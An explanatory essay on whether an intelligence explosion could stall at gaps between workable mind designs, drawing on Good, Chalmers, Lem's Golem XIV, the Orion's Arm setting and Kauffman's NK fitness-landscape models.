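# Does rapidly growing intelligence face a barrier of unstable or unreachable designs?

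## What a barrier to growing intelligence would be

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines repeatedly design better machines until intelligence soon far exceeds the human level. It would work through recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves itself or builds a better successor, and each gain helps with the next. People who doubt that the process would go far usually expect a shortage of something, such as computing power or new ideas. A different doubt, which goes back to the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV*, is that minds may work only at certain separate designs, with nothing usable in between. A mind that grew or rewrote itself only part of the way to the next design would then break down. It might stop learning or lose track of its goals. Growth would end at the edge of the region of working designs, even with computing power to spare.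 If each crossing between regions is harder than the one before, even a mind that has made several would probably meet one it cannot make.

A configuration is a complete design of a mind: its parts, their sizes, and how they connect or what program they run. It is stable if the mind keeps working and keeps its aims despite ordinary disturbances and small changes. A gap is a range of configurations between two working ones in which the mind works worse or not at all. A barrier is a gap too wide for a given mind to cross with the changes it can make, find or verify, so the same gap can be a barrier for one mind but not for another. Capacity means the resources a mind computes with, such as neurons, parameters, memory or speed.

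Roman Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, defines recursive self-improvement as a system getting better at getting better. Adding capacity by buying more memory is not enough, but engineering a faster type of memory counts. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies the term both to a system that improves its own files and to one that builds an entirely new system. Building a new system, or rebuilding, matters for barriers because it need not pass through the broken designs between the old design and the new one.

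### Good's argument and the step that would fail

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for an explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). With its unstated parts filled in, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose that humans build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
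3. So the machine can design a better machine than any that humans can design. Since humans designed the machine itself, it can design something better than itself.
4. The new machine is a better designer than its maker, so the same reasoning applies to it, then to its successor, and so on.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

A barrier breaks step 4. That step assumes that a more intelligent designer can always build something its less intelligent maker could not. Put a wide gap just above the machine and the assumption fails. Machine and maker can both build as far as the edge of the gap and no further, even though the machine is the cleverer of the two. (A gap just above the human level would break the argument earlier, since humans could not build the first machine.)

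The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this assumption the proportionality thesis and states it precisely. Let G(x) measure some capacity of a system x, such as intelligence or programming skill, and let G′(x) be the highest value of G among the systems x can create. The thesis holds that G′ rises at least in proportion to G. Suppose that humans, AI₀, can build a system AI₁ whose G is δ times theirs, where δ is greater than 1. The best system AI₁ can build then has at least δ times the G of the best system humans can build, so AI₁ can build an AI₂ with at least δ² times the human value. After n generations, the value is at least δⁿ times the human one. If δ is 1.1, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase.

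In these terms, a barrier at x means that G′(x) is no greater than G(x), although systems with higher values of G are possible. Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for some class of systems, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence, which he defines as a mind at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A barrier would therefore undermine his conclusion only if it lay below that level.

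A parody shows how much Good's argument depends on the proportionality thesis. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers recalls a teacher at a talk in Berkeley who applied Good's reasoning to teaching. A superteacher surpasses every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" must follow. Hardly anyone would believe this. Chalmers suggests that the proportionality thesis may fail for teaching because the brain's limited capacity brings diminishing returns, and that a defender of Good can say machine design differs in this respect. That may be true, but it is a claim about minds and their designs that Good's steps do not establish.

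### Four obstacles that look alike

We can't tell why a system stopped improving just from the fact that it stopped. Yampolskiy describes taking a program that rewrites other programs to run faster and applying it to its own code. The first pass might speed it up by 20%, the next by 3%, and after a few more passes nothing changes. A faster program of its kind may be impossible, or a much faster one may be possible but unreachable through any series of the program's own edits.

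If nothing faster can exist, the program has reached a ceiling. For intelligence, a ceiling is a level that no configuration can exceed. Single tasks have ceilings. Once a program plays perfect checkers, more intelligence cannot improve its play. Chalmers calls the general case "limits in intelligence space" and lists it first among three structural obstacles to an intelligence explosion. He grants that physics and the principles of computation may impose such limits. But he sees little reason to think that human thought is close to them, and it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to arrive near the top. This seems a good reply to someone who believes in a low ceiling, but it doesn't answer someone who argues for a gap, because they already agree that better designs exist beyond it.

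Diminishing returns, also on Chalmers's list, mean that each further gain takes more effort, but there is no gap to cross. In his example, a 10% increase in intelligence leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. An endless series of such steps ends about 21% above the start. But Ord points out that gains of 1, then ½, then ⅓, and so on eventually add up to more than any bound, so the outcome depends on how fast the gains shrink. Much of the recent criticism concerns diminishing returns or something close to them. Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the case for an explosion rests on growth assumptions without enough support, and economists' growth models include a term for ideas getting harder to find.

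Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He answers that small differences in the ability to design often produce large differences in the thing designed. He suggests that Alan Turing was not so far above the average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designs nothing of importance. This example supports less than he needs, because Turing and the average person have brains of the same general plan. It is evidence of steep gains within one region of designs, but it leaves open whether a mind in that region can reach another.

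A gap is a different kind of problem, in which no small change to a mind's design improves it, though better designs exist further away. The current design is then called a local maximum. The same thing can happen when rearranging a crowded living room. Moving only the sofa blocks the door, and moving only the bookcase covers the window, but swapping the two would improve the room. Someone who accepts only moves that make the room better will leave everything where it is. Yampolskiy notes that one might want a self-improving system that never becomes less intelligent, even temporarily, but that this may be impossible if the landscape of designs contains local maxima. Growth models usually exclude this case by assumption. Ord's simplest equations, for example, require the rate of improvement to stay above zero at every level, though he remarks in a footnote that a richer set of equations would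 permit temporary dips.

In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) prove that, under standard statistical assumptions, a self-modifying learner keeps a general guarantee that it can learn from examples only if the capacity of the designs it can reach stays below a fixed bound. A learner that grows without such a bound can make learnable tasks unlearnable for itself. This breakdown alone does not prove a gap, because a gap also requires that some still larger design work again. If none does, the learner has met a ceiling.

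Chalmers comes near the idea of a gap in two places. One is his remaining structural obstacle, "failure of takeoff": better minds are possible, but humans cannot create one from their starting point. (In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann describes a similar threshold for machines that build machines: the process degenerates below a critical size and can become explosive above it.) Chalmers answers that people can probably emulate a brain and then improve on it, and that most other routes to human-level AI, such as machine learning, are easy to extend once they work. Even if he is right, this shows only that people can take the first step above the human level.

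He then gives two replies to the worry that gradual improvement might end at a local maximum. First, the space of possible minds has an enormous number of dimensions, so there are very many paths through it. Second, a designer can climb by small steps, but it can also see a promising region some distance away and leap there, which he calls "hill-leaping". In the living room example, this means drawing the new arrangement on paper and then moving everything at once. He concedes that some regions might be out of reach by either method.

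The point about dimensions is less decisive than it seems. Local optima do become rarer as the number of dimensions grows, because a design is a local optimum only if every direction from it leads downward. But a mind must still find a direction that leads up, and if working designs are rare, most of the extra directions lead to designs that fail. Leaping to a distant design requires the designer to recognise that it is good before anyone has built it, and a proponent of a barrier can deny that the designer could do this.

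A mind's aims may change as it grows, so that it loses no ability but ends up pursuing something else. Growth need not stop, but it does if the mind foresees the change and therefore refuses to build the successor. Chalmers classes such refusals as "motivational defeaters", separate from structural obstacles, and thinks defeaters of this kind are more likely than any other to prevent an explosion. In his favourable case, people build systems that value scientific progress, and those systems naturally build successors that value it too. A stable configuration must keep its aims as well as its abilities, so a range of designs in which the aims do not survive is a gap, but only for a mind that cares about keeping them.

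### What a barrier argument has to establish

Researchers have given little attention to gaps between designs. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) sorts published criticisms of the intelligence explosion into doubts about growth assumptions, bottlenecks, limits on self-improvement, and faults in how people argue about catastrophe. It has no separate heading for gaps between designs. Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his article concentrated on the proportionality thesis or the structure of intelligence space. He suspects that his argument depends largely on those two matters.

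To get from gaps to a halt, an argument needs some or all of the following premises:

1. Gaps separate working designs.
2. The gaps are wider than the changes available to the mind that has to cross them.
3. The gaps grow harder to cross at higher levels.
4. There is no way round, such as copying, outside help or rebuilding.

Premises 1, 2 and 4 are enough to imply a halt. If a mind faces a gap above it that it can neither cross nor get around, it stays where it is, whether or not the gaps higher up are worse. Premise 3 makes a halt more likely with each level.

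Premise 1 has to cover every path open to the mind, because a gap on one path is no obstacle if another path leads to higher intelligence without a gap. One failed upgrade is therefore weak evidence for the premise.

A mind may be unable to carry out the changes in premise 2, to find them among all the possible changes, or to tell that they are good. Yampolskiy describes testing for intelligence above one's own level as an unsolved problem, and adds that small undetected errors may accumulate over the generations until the system breaks down. The set of changes a mind can reach may also grow, so a barrier today may not be one after the mind has made itself a better tool. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) distinguishes self-improving programs whose set of reachable changes is fixed from those in which it expands. In one of its examples, a coding agent writes a diagnostic script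 and keeps it, which lets it check repairs that it could not check before because the tests were unreliable.

For the same reason, premise 3 holds only if the difficulty of crossing gaps grows faster than the skill at crossing them. Good's intuition was that a more intelligent machine is a better designer, and it should then be better at crossing gaps too. One reason the difficulty might still grow faster, according to Yampolskiy, is that a system may need exponentially more intelligence to understand itself as it becomes more complex. A system that began with complete knowledge of its own workings could then lose that knowledge by improving. The outcome depends heavily on which grows faster. Suppose, for illustration, that a mind has a 10% chance of failing at the first gap. If that chance doubles at each further gap, the mind has less than a 9% chance of getting past four of them, but if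 it halves each time, the mind has about an 81% chance of never failing, however many gaps there are.

Premise 4 is the easiest to overlook. A mind that can copy itself can try a dangerous change on the copy and discard the failures. Someone outside with other abilities may be able to get the mind across the gap. Rebuilding avoids the gap, provided that somebody knows what to build. Copying and speed also get around a barrier in a looser sense, since they let minds accomplish more without a new design. Chalmers makes this point about a ceiling, but it also applies to a gap. He imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project, the wartime atomic bomb programme, did in five years, and judges that it would be many levels above humans even if its algorithms could not be much improved.

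## Stanisław Lem's Golem XIV: intelligence that grows in separate levels

*Golem XIV* is a philosophical essay in the form of fiction, in which a superintelligent computer lectures to scientists about human beings and about itself. The first lecture came out in 1973 and the complete text in 1981. The complete text appears in English in the collection *Imaginary Magnitude*, where Lem surrounds the lectures with a foreword, a hostile introduction and an afterword, all attributed to invented authors.

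In the story, the Pentagon spends $276 billion on computers to take over American military strategy. A national computer network breeds the later models at night, when it has spare capacity, and gets through 65 generations in about ten years. A retired general who defends the builders explains that they knew a lesser mind could not assemble a greater one, so they aimed for an embryo that would keep developing by itself. The embryo had to start above a threshold, just as uranium must exceed a critical mass to sustain a chain reaction. Golem XIV, the last of its series, develops as they hoped and then loses interest in war. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology takes it in, along with Honest Annie, a more powerful machine that has stopped replying to people.

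The general describes a single threshold, much like the one von Neumann described for machines that build machines, and he mentions no obstacle above it. Golem, in Lecture XLIII, describes a series of obstacles.

### The argument of Lecture XLIII

Golem puts the human brain at zero on a scale of intelligence, with animal brains below it, and imagines strengthening a human brain. Its IQ climbs to 200, 300, then 400 before it enters the first of several "zones of silence". Golem compares this to a balloon rising into a layer of cloud and coming out above it, except that the brain comes out stronger.

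A zone of silence is a gap between two levels at which minds can work. Inside it, a brain has changed too much to work as it did before, but not enough to work in the new way. Natural selection cannot take a species across, because every generation has to survive, and animals that have lost their faculties die. Biologists would describe such a species as stuck at a local optimum. According to Golem, this is why the human brain stopped growing where it did. A brain can cross only if something outside it restructures it while it cannot function.

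Golem also claims that the many different obstacles to a mind's growth are clustered in layers with gaps between them, rather than spread evenly so that growth becomes steadily harder. A mind in one of these gaps can keep learning without limit, but only in the manner of its own level. People could make discoveries forever and still think as humans do. A barrier of this kind is therefore compatible with endless progress in science and technology, and someone who measured intelligence by its results might not notice that it had stopped growing.

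A mind about to enter a zone cannot know whether it faces "a trap or a tunnel". Golem says it can be proved that no general theory could answer this question for every mind below a zone. It compares this limit to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The comparison does not settle whether the theorem has this consequence for minds that change themselves.

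Each zone has several exits. The first has two, one easier than the other, and the next has at least three. Different exits lead to different kinds of mind, some of which can never get through another zone. A mind can therefore come out of a zone working better than ever, with no way of knowing at the time that the exit it took allows no further growth.

Golem warns that a mind that has crossed two or three zones may wrongly expect to cross the rest. Survivorship bias is another reason to distrust that expectation. A mind with an even chance of crossing each zone will cross three one time in eight, and only the minds that cross survive to draw conclusions from their record.

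### Golem's crossing and Golem XIII's failure

Below the first zone, Golem divided itself into one part that underwent the restructuring and another that carried it out. This gave the changing part a helpful environment instead of an indifferent one, and Golem says that every creature that wants to transform itself must find a similar trick. Golem entered the zone without any assurance that it would come out the other side, but it kept a rescue routine meant to revive it if it failed.

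Looking back from a higher level, Golem judges that it had "more luck than sense", because the rescue routine could not have worked. A mind that gets stuck in a zone disintegrates, and since the process is partly irreversible, nothing is left to restore it from.

A stored copy would have been a better precaution, but Golem doesn't mention one in its account of its crossing. Lem might have had a reason to exclude copies, since he gives minds a quantum substrate and an unknown quantum state cannot be copied exactly. That reason would not apply to a mind that was an ordinary digital program.

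Golem XIII's builders rejected it at the factory during assembly because they thought it had an incurable schizophrenic defect. Golem XIV attributes the failure to where Golem XIII started in the first zone. This zone bulges downward, so two roads lead through it, and Golem XIV happened to start near the shorter one. The builders had unknowingly put Golem XIII at a place where it bored deep into the zone, rose higher than Golem XIV ever had, and then got stuck. Golem XIV knows this only from theory, because nobody can communicate with Golem XIII any more.

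Both explanations fit the symptoms. To decide between them, the builders would have had to make the same design again with more care. If the fault came back, it would be in the design rather than the manufacturing. Even a recurring fault would not prove that Golem XIII had been in a gap, unless some more advanced design worked.

The story ends with the same uncertainty. One night both machines draw extra power from the grid for a few minutes, then never speak again. The scientist who writes the afterword, a friend of Golem's, cannot tell whether they reached a higher level or failed in the attempt. Television commentators decide that Golem was already deranged when it gave its last lecture. If higher minds become unable or unwilling to talk to lower ones, people may be unable to tell whether those minds have succeeded or broken down.

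Until that night, Golem had chosen to stay at its level. It says that it could have gone further, but that any route would have closed off a great many others, and that no mind can turn back. Even a mind that can cross to the next level may therefore do well to wait, if its choices are irreversible and it can't foresee where they lead. Chalmers would class this reason for stopping as a motivational defeater.

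### What Lem argues and what he asserts

If there are gaps between levels of intelligence, Golem is right that natural selection cannot take a species across the wide ones without help. But Golem supports the existence of these gaps mainly with analogies.

One of these comparisons is with insects, which evolved an external skeleton early. They have since produced more species than all other animals together, but Golem says they will never get beyond the limits set by that skeleton. The human brain, too, is still restricted by structures inherited from the nervous systems of very distant ancestors, some 300 million years ago. These cases make it plausible that early designs can trap a lineage that has to build on what it already has. They are much weaker evidence about a mind that can engineer itself, because an engineer who wants an internal skeleton can start again with one.

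Golem also finds signs of a nearby barrier in human beings. One is that the brain grew for about two million years and then stopped. But it would also have stopped if a larger brain had needed more food than it helped its owner get, which is a case of diminishing returns. The other sign is the occasional genius, which Golem compares to surface tension, an unusual effect that occurs at the boundary between a liquid and the air. But Golem also explains genius as a rare combination of ordinary genes, which would turn up now and then in any large and varied population, whether or not it was near a barrier.

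Lem's picture depends on the levels being discrete, and this is its weakest point. Golem admits that it does not know why they are discrete, or even whether anyone could find out. It remarks that nature is lumpy at every scale, from atoms to stars, but concedes that this explains nothing. If intelligence did not grow in discrete levels, Lem's picture would become one of diminishing returns.

It is also unclear what the first barrier consists of. Golem says the human brain stopped advancing because of its material, since protein limits how well nerve cells can work together. If the obstacle lies in the material, changing the material should be a way around it. But Golem also met a first zone, even though a machine that thinks with light doesn't have protein's limit.

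Golem comes closest to a real argument when it explains why no mind can plan its own crossing to the next level. A mind can describe itself only as well as its level allows, and designing the next mind takes resources that only the next mind has. Golem compares this to a club whose entrance fee is always more than the candidate has. Taken literally, the argument means that nobody could ever cross, yet Golem did. It can support only the weaker claim that nobody can cross with a guarantee of success. The limit is on what a mind can verify, so crossing by trial and error remains possible. The Pentagon obtained Golem that way, by letting a network breed designs that nobody had worked out in advance.

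The demand for energy rises from level to level, but Lem doesn't claim that each crossing is harder than the last. A human thinker needs a few hundred watts, while a brain of the twelfth zone would need an ocean to cool it, and one of the eighteenth would turn the continents to lava. Such a mind would have to leave Earth and settle around a star. This is a shortage of resources rather than a gap between levels, and at least one mind, Honest Annie, gets round it by releasing nuclear energy through thought. Higher minds also surround themselves with supporting structures that help them tackle the next barrier. The difficulties and the means of dealing with them both grow, and Golem gives no reason to think that the difficulties grow faster.

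### Orion's Arm: a new mind built from the old one

Orion's Arm is a collaborative science-fiction world, written online as an encyclopedia of the far future. It borrows "toposophy", Golem's word for the study of possible minds and the routes between them, and develops the idea in more technical detail. Its writers credit Lem with the name "toposophic barriers", though in Lecture XLIII Golem speaks of "interzonal barriers".

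In this world, ordinary enhancement works well at first. People and AIs add memory, extra processors and libraries of skills, and each addition makes the next one easier, so progress accelerates. Eventually, though, adding capacity stops improving the quality of a mind's thinking. More speed doesn't help either, just as an insect whose mind ran a thousand times faster still couldn't understand advanced mathematics.

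A mind that has reached this point cannot cross the barrier by enhancing itself, but its memories and parts of its structure can be used to build a mind of the next level. The encyclopedia calls this an ascension, though some inhabitants of its setting prefer to call it a reincarnation. Very little of the old mentality may survive, and goals that were crucial to the old mind may become unstable or irrelevant to the new one. A mind that cares about its goals may refuse to be rebuilt in this way, but anyone else who has the skill to build the successor, and doesn't mind what it wants, can still do so.

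In Golem's story, a mind's ability drops as its capacity grows and it enters a zone, because the old functions fail. At the barrier in Orion's Arm, ability levels off because the architecture has reached its ceiling. There is also a gap, meaning that changing the architecture a little at a time makes the mind worse. If a real AI system stopped benefiting from more hardware, this would fit the idea of a ceiling but would be no evidence of a gap. To show a gap, somebody would have to try small changes to the architecture and find that they made the system worse.

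Minds that expand without changing their design can become unstable. *Bloatware Syndrome, The*, a fictional encyclopedia entry by Anders Sandberg (2001) that two other contributors later modified, describes minds that want greater abilities but fear the change of personality that might come with them. They enlarge their hardware and software enormously but leave the underlying design alone. The resulting mind has great brute force but little insight, and it develops internal inconsistencies, parasitic ideas and eventually rebellious sub-personalities. In the end it goes mad, sheds the additions and returns to what it was, or gives up its obsession and ascends to a higher level. The condition is also called King Gnuff's Curse, after a Lem story about a king so afraid of assassins that he extends himself until he has become his own capital city, and then his nightmares stage a successful revolt.

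According to Sandberg, the cause is that the mind's old design cannot integrate a huge amount of new material into a whole. A rough count shows how this could happen. Ten parts of a mind form 45 pairs, each a possible conflict, and a hundred parts form 4,950. This tenfold enlargement creates 110 times as many possible conflicts, which the mind may be unable to settle in the same way and with the same effort as before. A new design could avoid most of them, for instance by grouping the parts so that each deals with only a few others. On this account, the trouble comes from enlarging a mind without reorganising it, and a mind that notices early enough can undo the damage, which Golem XIII could not do.

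Over time, the inhabitants of this world turn crossing barriers into a branch of engineering. For centuries they disagree about whether any level exists beyond the first. Then an institute designs an AI with a slightly higher barrier than usual. The AI is single-minded and useless, but it shows that barriers have openings, and 25 years later somebody gets through the second one. Orion's Arm's *Toposophic Levels and Mental Abilities* describes minds as discovering the higher barriers by breaking through them. Most questions about a barrier remain undecidable for minds below it, but once others have studied it thoroughly, there are established methods for getting past. Golem similarly remarks that some tasks can be done without risk only after somebody has done them at full risk. A barrier that destroys nearly all the first minds to attempt it may therefore be no great obstacle to later ones,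 provided that one survivor returns to explain how to cross it.

The encyclopedia also states three open problems, which make Golem's remarks about exits more exact:

- The Finitude Problem asks whether the series of levels comes to an end.
- The Uniqueness Problem asks whether every way past a given barrier leads to the same kind of mind.
- The Convergence Problem asks whether two different kinds of mind can later reach the same higher one.

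If every route led to the same kind of mind, the choice of route would not matter. If the routes led to different minds that could later converge, a bad choice would only delay a mind's development. But if some routes never rejoined the others, a mind could cross a barrier and still end up at a dead end, which is Golem's delayed failure. Within the fiction, one type of AI turns out to be equivalent to minds of human origin at the second level, but researchers have failed to show the same for two closely related types. The writers invented these results, so they are not evidence about real minds, but anyone who claims that real minds face barriers would also have to answer whether different routes lead to the same kind of mind and, if not, whether they can later converge.

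### The arithmetic of successive barriers

Neither work of fiction gives the odds of passing a barrier. But if pₖ is the chance that a mind passes barrier k, given that it has reached it, then the chance of passing the first n barriers is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Suppose the chance is 0.9 at every barrier. A mind passes five of them with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59. Now suppose that the barriers get harder, and that the chance at barrier n is 0.9ⁿ. The first five chances are then 0.9, 0.81, 0.73, 0.66 and 0.59, and their product is 0.9 to the power 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5, that is 0.9¹⁵, or 0.21. The difference becomes enormous further up:

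| Barriers to pass | Chance of 0.9 at every barrier | Chance of 0.9ⁿ at barrier n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 21% |
| 10 | 35% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 12% | about 1 in 4 billion |

On average, a mind passes nine barriers before it fails in the first case, and about three in the second.

Even in the first case, no mind ascends for ever, because the chance of passing n barriers, 0.9ⁿ, falls towards zero as n grows. Let qₖ = 1 − pₖ be the chance of failing at barrier k. An endless ascent has a positive probability only if the barriers become safer quickly enough for the sum q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + … to be finite.

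This is because 1 − q is never greater than e⁻q, where e is about 2.718. The chance of passing all of the first n barriers is the product of their 1 − q terms, so it is at most e raised to the power −(q₁ + … + qₙ). If that sum grows without bound, the chance falls to zero.

A finite sum is also enough, as long as no single barrier is certain to stop the mind. Above some height, the remaining chances of failure then add up to less than one half. The chance of failing at one or more of those barriers is no greater than that sum, so a mind that gets that high will more likely than not go on forever. It has some chance of getting that high because there are only finitely many barriers below, and it can pass each of them.

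Even if the risk at each barrier shrinks towards zero, a mind can be certain to fail eventually if the risk shrinks too slowly. If the chance of failure starts at 10% and falls in inverse proportion to the level, to 5% at the second barrier and 3.3% at the third, the sum of the chances has no bound. This is Ord's series again, but here its slow shrinking works against the mind. The mind has a 47% chance of passing a thousand barriers and a little under a 25% chance of passing a million, but it is certain to fail eventually. If the chance of failure instead falls with the square of the level, to 2.5% at the second barrier and 1.1% at the third, the sum is about 16% and the mind has an 84% chance of never failing.

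If Golem is right that crossing one zone teaches a mind little about the next, we have no reason to expect the risk to shrink like this, and a single mind would sooner or later get stuck. But an intelligence explosion need not be endless. If only two barriers lay between humans and superintelligence, a mind would have an 81% chance of passing both in the first case above and a 73% chance in the second.

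The chance of success also rises if more than one mind makes the attempt. In the harder case, one mind has a 21% chance of passing five barriers. If ten minds try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 90%. Copying can help even more. Suppose that the chance of passing each barrier is 0.9, and that each mind that passes makes one copy of itself before both go on. Let x be the chance that the whole line eventually dies out. The first mind fails at once with probability 0.1. Otherwise it leaves two minds, and both of their lines have to die out, so x = 0.1 + 0.9x². The relevant solution is x = 1/9, so the line has an 89% chance of continuing forever, whereas a single mind that made no copies would certainly fail eventually.

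Copying once after each crossing does not keep the line from dying out if the barriers keep getting harder. If the chance of crossing barrier n is 0.9ⁿ, it falls below half at the seventh barrier. From then on, doubling the survivors no longer replaces the minds lost, on average.

These calculations assume that the minds succeed or fail independently. Exact copies that make the same change in the same way would probably all succeed or all fail, so copying helps only if the copies try different things. They could easily do so in Lem's world, because every zone has several exits. Golem delayed its ascent because taking one route meant giving up the others, but a mind that could copy itself could send a copy along each route.

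## Two mathematical models of getting stuck and breaking down

In Lem's story, Golem XIII could not reach the next working design, and its current one was falling apart. Biologists have a separate mathematical model for each problem. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman developed the NK model, in which a search by small improvements gets stuck even though better designs exist. The ecologist Robert May worked out when a system of many interacting parts becomes unstable as it grows. Neither was writing about minds, but their assumptions are explicit, so we can ask which assumptions would hold for a mind.

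### How interdependent parts create local optima

A design in the NK model has N parts, each in one of two states, 0 or 1. A design's score, which biologists call its fitness, is the average of its parts' contributions. Each part's contribution depends on its own state and on the states of K other parts. K can range from 0, where no part affects any other, to N − 1, where every part affects all the rest. For each part, the modeller draws a random contribution between 0 and 1 for every combination of these K + 1 states. Two designs are neighbours if they differ in a single part.

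Kauffman and Weinberger (1989), in *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, give an example with three parts that all affect one another. The design 111 scores 0.70, more than any of the three designs one change away. The best design, 100, scores 0.83 and is two changes away, but making either change first lowers the score, to 0.63 for 110 or 0.40 for 101. Switching the third part of 111 raises its own contribution from 0.5 to 0.6 but lowers the first part's from 0.7 to 0.6 and the second part's from 0.9 to 0.7, so the overall score falls.

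If K is 0, this cannot happen. Each part has a better state whatever the others do, so a search that changes one part at a time and accepts only improvements always reaches the best design. Kauffman and Weinberger simulated such searches for larger values of K. With 16 parts, they found:

| Other parts that affect each part (K) | Local optima found | Average steps before the search stops | Average score where it stops |
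|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (by theory) | 8.6 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 26 | 8.1 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 184 | 6.6 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 1,109 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| 15 (all the others) | 4,370 | 3.3 | 0.65 |

When every part of a design affects every other, changing one part randomly redraws every part's contribution to the score, so a design's score can't be used to predict its neighbours' scores. Kauffman and Levin (1987) analysed this fully random case in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*. A design is a local optimum if it scores higher than its N neighbours, each of which differs from it in one part. Each of those N + 1 designs is equally likely to be the best, so a design has a 1/(N + 1) chance of being a local optimum. There are 2ᴺ designs, which gives an average of 2ᴺ/(N + 1) local optima. For N = 20, that is about 50,000 among roughly a million designs. A search that can also change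 two parts at once compares each design with 210 others instead of 20, and only about 5,000 of the local optima remain.

Searches in the fully random case are also short. On average, each improvement moves the design halfway from its current rank to the top, which halves the share of neighbours that are better still. A search therefore usually ends after on the order of ln N steps, which is about 3 for 20 parts and 7 for 1,000. From the worst design of 20 parts, a search has 20 ways up, then about 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25. Multiplying these numbers shows that the search could end at no more than about 3,000 of the 50,000 optima, so its starting point rules out nearly all of them.

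The results get worse as fully connected designs get larger. In Kauffman and Weinberger's simulations, the average score where the search stopped fell from 0.65 with 16 parts to 0.58 with 96, while a random design scores 0.5. The score of the best possible design does not seem to fall, so the search stops further below it in larger designs. But if each part depends on only two others, the search still reaches about 0.70 with 96 parts. In this model, adding parts makes a design harder to improve only if the number of dependencies per part grows too.

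How strongly the parts of real systems depend on one another is an empirical question. Kauffman and Weinberger applied their model to antibodies, which the immune system improves by mutation and selection over about six to eight steps. The model matches that number when each amino acid in the relevant region depends on about 40 others. This estimate is indirect because they chose K to fit the number of steps, but it puts antibodies well short of the fully random case.

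### Why each success makes the next one harder

A search stuck on a local optimum can escape by changing many parts at once. Chalmers's hill-leaping designer sees a promising region before jumping, while Kauffman and Levin consider a blind jump, long enough that the new design's score is unrelated to the old one's. No local optimum can trap this search, because it can reach any design from any other. But each improvement takes longer to find than the one before.

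Suppose half of all designs are better than the current one. Finding one of them takes two tries on average. The new design typically ranks halfway between the old one and the best, so a quarter of all designs are still better than it. The next improvement therefore takes about four tries, and the one after that about eight.

The mathematics of record-breaking gives a more exact answer. If we draw scores at random, the nth draw is the best so far with probability 1/n, since each of the n draws is equally likely to be the best. The expected number of records in n draws, counting the first draw, is therefore

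1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n,

which is close to ln n + 0.58. This sum reaches 10 after about 12,000 draws and 20 after about 270 million. The doubling rule would give only about 1,000 draws for ten records. It is too optimistic because it treats every success as average, whereas a lucky draw sometimes lands so near the top that the next success takes an extremely long time. In the long run, each further record multiplies the total number of draws by about 2.7.

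Kauffman and Levin tested the doubling rule on two problems. In simulated gene networks, where they rewired half the connections at each try, the results followed the rule closely. They also looked for the shortest round trip through 100 cities by rearranging the route at random. Each doubling of the number of tries yielded about 0.8 improvements, compared with the 1 predicted by the doubling rule and the 0.69 predicted by the record argument.

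On its own, this argument describes diminishing returns. It does not depend on gaps, since blind jumps would be just as slow on a smooth landscape. But if a mind can cross gaps only by blind jumps, the argument gives a clear reason to expect each crossing to take longer than the last. Growth then slows unless the mind's rate of trying designs rises with each success by at least the same factor of 2.7, so tripling the rate would be enough but doubling it would not.

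The difficulty may also stop rising. *The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition* describes search problems in which the time needed to find a solution grows with the size of the problem, reaches a maximum, and then falls once the system shifts to another type of solution. The paper examines whether the origin of eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, was such a shift. Similarly, a mind might find it easier to improve after discovering a new type of design.

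Searching blindly slows improvement. In the round-trip problem, Kauffman and Levin also tried smaller changes. A search that made one exchange of cities at a time improved quickly but stopped after about 60 improvements. With two or three exchanges at a time, it kept improving. Four at a time was slower, and rearranging the whole route was slower still. They attribute this to long jumps losing the information that the current region is a good one. A search therefore works best with long jumps at first, while almost any region is an improvement, and smaller changes later.

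### Ridges, valleys and very long climbs

The evolutionary biologist Sergey Gavrilets has argued that the picture of isolated peaks is misleading for landscapes with many dimensions, because working designs can form connected ridges. Suppose each design has 1,000 neighbours and one design in 500, scattered at random, works. A working design then has about two working neighbours, each of those has about two, and most working designs belong to one connected network. If only one design in 5,000 works, a working design has 0.2 working neighbours on average, and the chains soon end. The threshold for a large network is about one working neighbour per design. More dimensions give each design more neighbours, so working designs can be rarer and still connect.

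Proteins are a real example because many different sequences fold into nearly the same shape, and single mutations link these sequences into large networks. Researchers have found similar paths between trained neural networks.

A ridge lets a mind move a long way without breaking down, but it may not lead to anything better. *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* (2017) sketches a proof that, in a large class of NK landscapes, routes that lead uphill all the way to the highest peak disappear as the number of parts grows. A mind on such a landscape would have to accept many changes that bring no gain, without knowing whether they would eventually lead to a way up.

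Populations can also cross a narrow valley, contrary to what Golem says about natural selection. *The Rate at Which Asexual Populations Cross Fitness Valleys* (Weissman, Desai and colleagues, 2009) analyses mutations that are harmful or neutral alone but beneficial together. In a large population, the second mutation usually appears in one of the few carriers of the first, before the first has spread, so the whole population does not have to pass through the valley. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* calls this stochastic tunnelling.

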